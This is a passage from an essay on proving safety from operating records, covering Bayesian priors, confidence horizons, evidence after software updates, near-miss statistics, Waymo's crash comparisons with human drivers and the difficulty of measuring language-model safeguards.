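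Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90 percent on the verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, and on how often similar systems turned out to be as safe as their developers believed. Engineers can't use this prior to support a claim that the death rate is below the design goal, however far the car drives without a death.

A single death can cancel the advantage of a strong prior. If one person dies, the conservative method with 90 percent prior confidence requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The conservative method requires more because a death is very unlikely in a car that meets the goal, so one death is strong evidence for the worst case.

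### Extending confidence step by step

A manufacturer can show that the risk is acceptable for a small fleet over a short period, then use that period's record to justify the next step. It doesn't have to prove at the start that every car it will ever build is safe. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation over which the risk stays within an accepted bound.

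Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for engineers who are 95 percent confident that a system has no relevant faults. After n hours without a failure, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. Suppose a company tests its vehicles for 10,000 hours without a failure. This supports another 100,000 hours of operation, enough for 20 vehicles to run 5,000 hours each in the first year. If that year also passes without a failure, the company has 110,000 failure-free hours, which support another 1.1 million. It could then run 220 vehicles for one year or the original 20 for eleven years.

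Most of this confidence comes from the prior. If there is a 95 percent chance that the system has no faults, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 5 percent, even before testing. In the worst case, the 10,000 clean hours reduce the chance of a failure in the next 100,000 hours only to about 3.6 percent, and in the next 10,000 hours to 1.3 percent. Without any prior information, Bloomfield and Rushby would put the chance that n clean hours are followed by another n at only about one half.

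Koopman objects to this stepwise approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it when there is a justified prior, but points out that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the approach is ethically sound because the risk is tolerable at every stage, and successful operation then lowers the estimate further.

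I find the reply convincing for a system with a simple, verified guard. It is weaker for a car that relies on a trained model to detect pedestrians, because Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt that engineers can understand such a model well enough to be confident it has no faults. Pedestrians also bear part of the early risk without having chosen to use the car, and the company's customers can't accept that risk for them.

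The prior may also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which careful safety assessments failed badly. Strigini (2025) shows how much such a possibility matters. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10 percent have one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of up to about

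0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the assessment was wrong, so making the good models even safer would hardly change the result. Safe operation does change it. Even if nobody knows how bad the bad models are, 1,000 flights without an accident lower the bound to about 4 in 100,000, and 100,000 flights lower it to about 5 in ten million.

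### Old evidence after an update

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Software companies update their models often, and a new version may have faults that the old one didn't have, as happened with Waymo's school bus problem.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version still applies to a new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles in the earlier example, and the company wants to make the same claim for a new version.

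| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the engineers began with strong evidence that the old version met its design goal but believe only that the new one is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

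More evidence from before the change doesn't remove this doubt. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. Engineers are 90 percent confident that it will do no worse there. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new area, they can be 84.4 percent confident that the car meets its target there. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this confidence only to 89.9 percent, and further scenarios from the old area hardly increase it.

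Companies should still fix faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves safety in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. But they should test each repair as they would any other change, and not assume that the operating record from before the repair still fully applies.

### A low risk or a lowered one?

A clean record can show that a risk is low, but not that a particular measure lowered it. If the factory has three years without an incident after it installs the scanner, it may also have had three years without one before. To find the scanner's effect, engineers need to compare incident rates with and without it.

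Suppose the factory counts a near miss each time the arm stops less than 10 centimetres from a person. It records 20 in the year before a measure and 10 in the year after, with the same number of hours worked near the arm. If the measure had no effect, each of the 30 near misses would be equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or fewer in the second year would then be 4.9 percent. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is twice that, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the factory can't rule out chance.

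The measure may still have worked. The best estimate is that near misses halved, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 80 percent to a rise of about 12 percent. With so few events, the usual test would detect a true halving less than half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the factory would need enough exposure to expect roughly 50 near misses before the measure and 25 after.

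**Changed exposure** can lower the number of near misses without any change in safety. If people worked near the arm for half as many hours in the second year, 10 near misses would be the same rate as 20 in the first. Engineers can easily correct for hours, but the kind of work also matters, because an hour of maintenance beside the arm may be more dangerous than a day of ordinary production.

**Under-reporting** distorts the comparison if it changes when the safety measure is introduced. Suppose 20 near misses happen every year and workers report them by hand. If managers start to blame people for near misses and half go unreported, the count falls to 10 and the measure appears to work. A new system that records every near miss automatically could raise the count and make a good measure look harmful.

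**Regression to the mean** is easy to overlook because companies tend to install safety measures where something has just gone wrong. Suppose 100 identical arms each have two near misses a year on average. In a given year, about five of them will have five or more by chance alone, and those five will average about 5.4. If the company fits new scanners to them, they will probably average two again the next year, even if the scanners do nothing. The scanners would appear to have prevented 63 percent of near misses on those arms.

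A control group solves much of this. The company could pick the ten worst arms, fit the new scanner to five of them chosen at random, and compare the two groups over the following year. Both groups would regress to the mean, and a change in working hours or reporting would probably affect both. If the company intends to fit the scanner to every arm, it can do so in random order and use the arms still waiting as the control group.

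### Emergency braking and the F-16

Researchers can measure the effect of automatic emergency braking by comparing cars with and without it, ideally of the same model. Waymo states in the notes to its safety figures that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. These are only about a quarter of all crashes, so the system would prevent roughly one crash in eight.

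The 50 percent figure is for one safety measure, so it is more useful to a designer of guards than a crash rate for a whole vehicle. But according to Waymo, studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and by the PARTS consortium often combine several manufacturers, so a good average could hide a poor system. Where the system is an optional extra, careful drivers may be more likely to buy it. Researchers should also count crashes in which a car that brakes suddenly is hit from behind. Waymo cites the figure to argue that its own cars achieve more, and gives no margin of error.

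The F-16's ground-collision system provides a different kind of evidence. No control group is needed to show that it saved the student pilot who fainted, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. For most other measures, it is less clear what would have happened without them.

But saves alone don't give a success rate. Analysts also need to count the cases in which the system should have acted but did not, and measure any harm from needless recoveries. One success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent, and even 12 successes in 12 attempts would be compatible with a rate of up to 22 percent. A system that failed 22 percent of the time would still be well worth having, since without it nearly all of those aircraft would probably have crashed.

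### Waymo and human drivers

Driverless taxis provide the most field evidence on a system built around AI components. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. Excluding motorways, the company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be chance.

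Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the IIHS, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*. This was difficult mainly because Waymo has to report even slight contact, while human drivers don't report many of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless and test vehicles from several companies. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which works against the driverless cars.

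| | Waymo's comparison | Comparison by Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower (95% interval: 60 to 75%) |

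The two results support each other, but they aren't fully independent because Teoh and colleagues used mileage figures from Waymo. Their overall result is based on 64 crashes, so the details are uncertain. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

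The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported crashes. Under-reporting alone can't explain Waymo's overall result, because without that adjustment its cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

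Several other criticisms apply to both comparisons.

- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it doesn't show that the cars are as safe as a careful driver.
- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This affects injury rates more than crash rates.
- Waymo combines many software versions. A long good record could hide a recent version that is worse, though recent miles make up much of the total because the fleet has grown so fast.
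- The results apply to the places and conditions where the cars drove. Waymo's figures include no significant snow, for example, and neither comparison covers motorways.

Vehicle age probably explains little of the difference. In a 25-million-mile insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90 percent fewer than recent models. Waymo has an interest in a good result, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

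Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether the risk of death has fallen. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the rule-of-three table, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in their rate.

I think the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the areas studied. It doesn't show how much any one measure contributed, because the cars have several kinds of sensor, obey speed limits, are never impaired by alcohol and can get help from remote staff. We couldn't use the comparison with human drivers to predict how many more crashes there would be if Waymo removed one of its monitors. To find out, the company would have to compare versions that differ only in that monitor, most safely in simulation.

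### Language-model safeguards

Comparable field evidence for language-model safeguards seems scarce. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 measures how often its classifiers trigger, and tests in which people attack a model measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat. Neither compares the number of cyberattacks or other harms with and without the safeguard.

Such harms are harder to count than crashes. They often happen where the company can't see them, and a victim may never learn that a model was involved. A blocked user may turn to another company's model, so one company's records can improve while the total harm stays the same. Attackers also change their methods after a safeguard appears, so the safeguard's success rate last month may not hold. If a company switches on a safeguard for every user on the same day, it has no control group.

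Companies could fairly easily run trials for everyday errors. A shop could apply a new permission rule to a random half of its refund agent's sessions, then have the payments audited by people who don't know which sessions had the rule. If each half had the same number of sessions, and the auditors found 40 improper refunds without the rule and 20 with it, the p-value would be about 0.01. The shop should also count the valid refunds that the rule blocked.

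A company can't responsibly run the same trial on a safeguard against helping someone build a weapon, because half of the users would get the model without the safeguard. Waiting to see whether attacks become rarer wouldn't work well either. If an attack would otherwise happen once in ten years, the company would need about 30 years without one to show that the rate had fallen, and its models would change many times before then.
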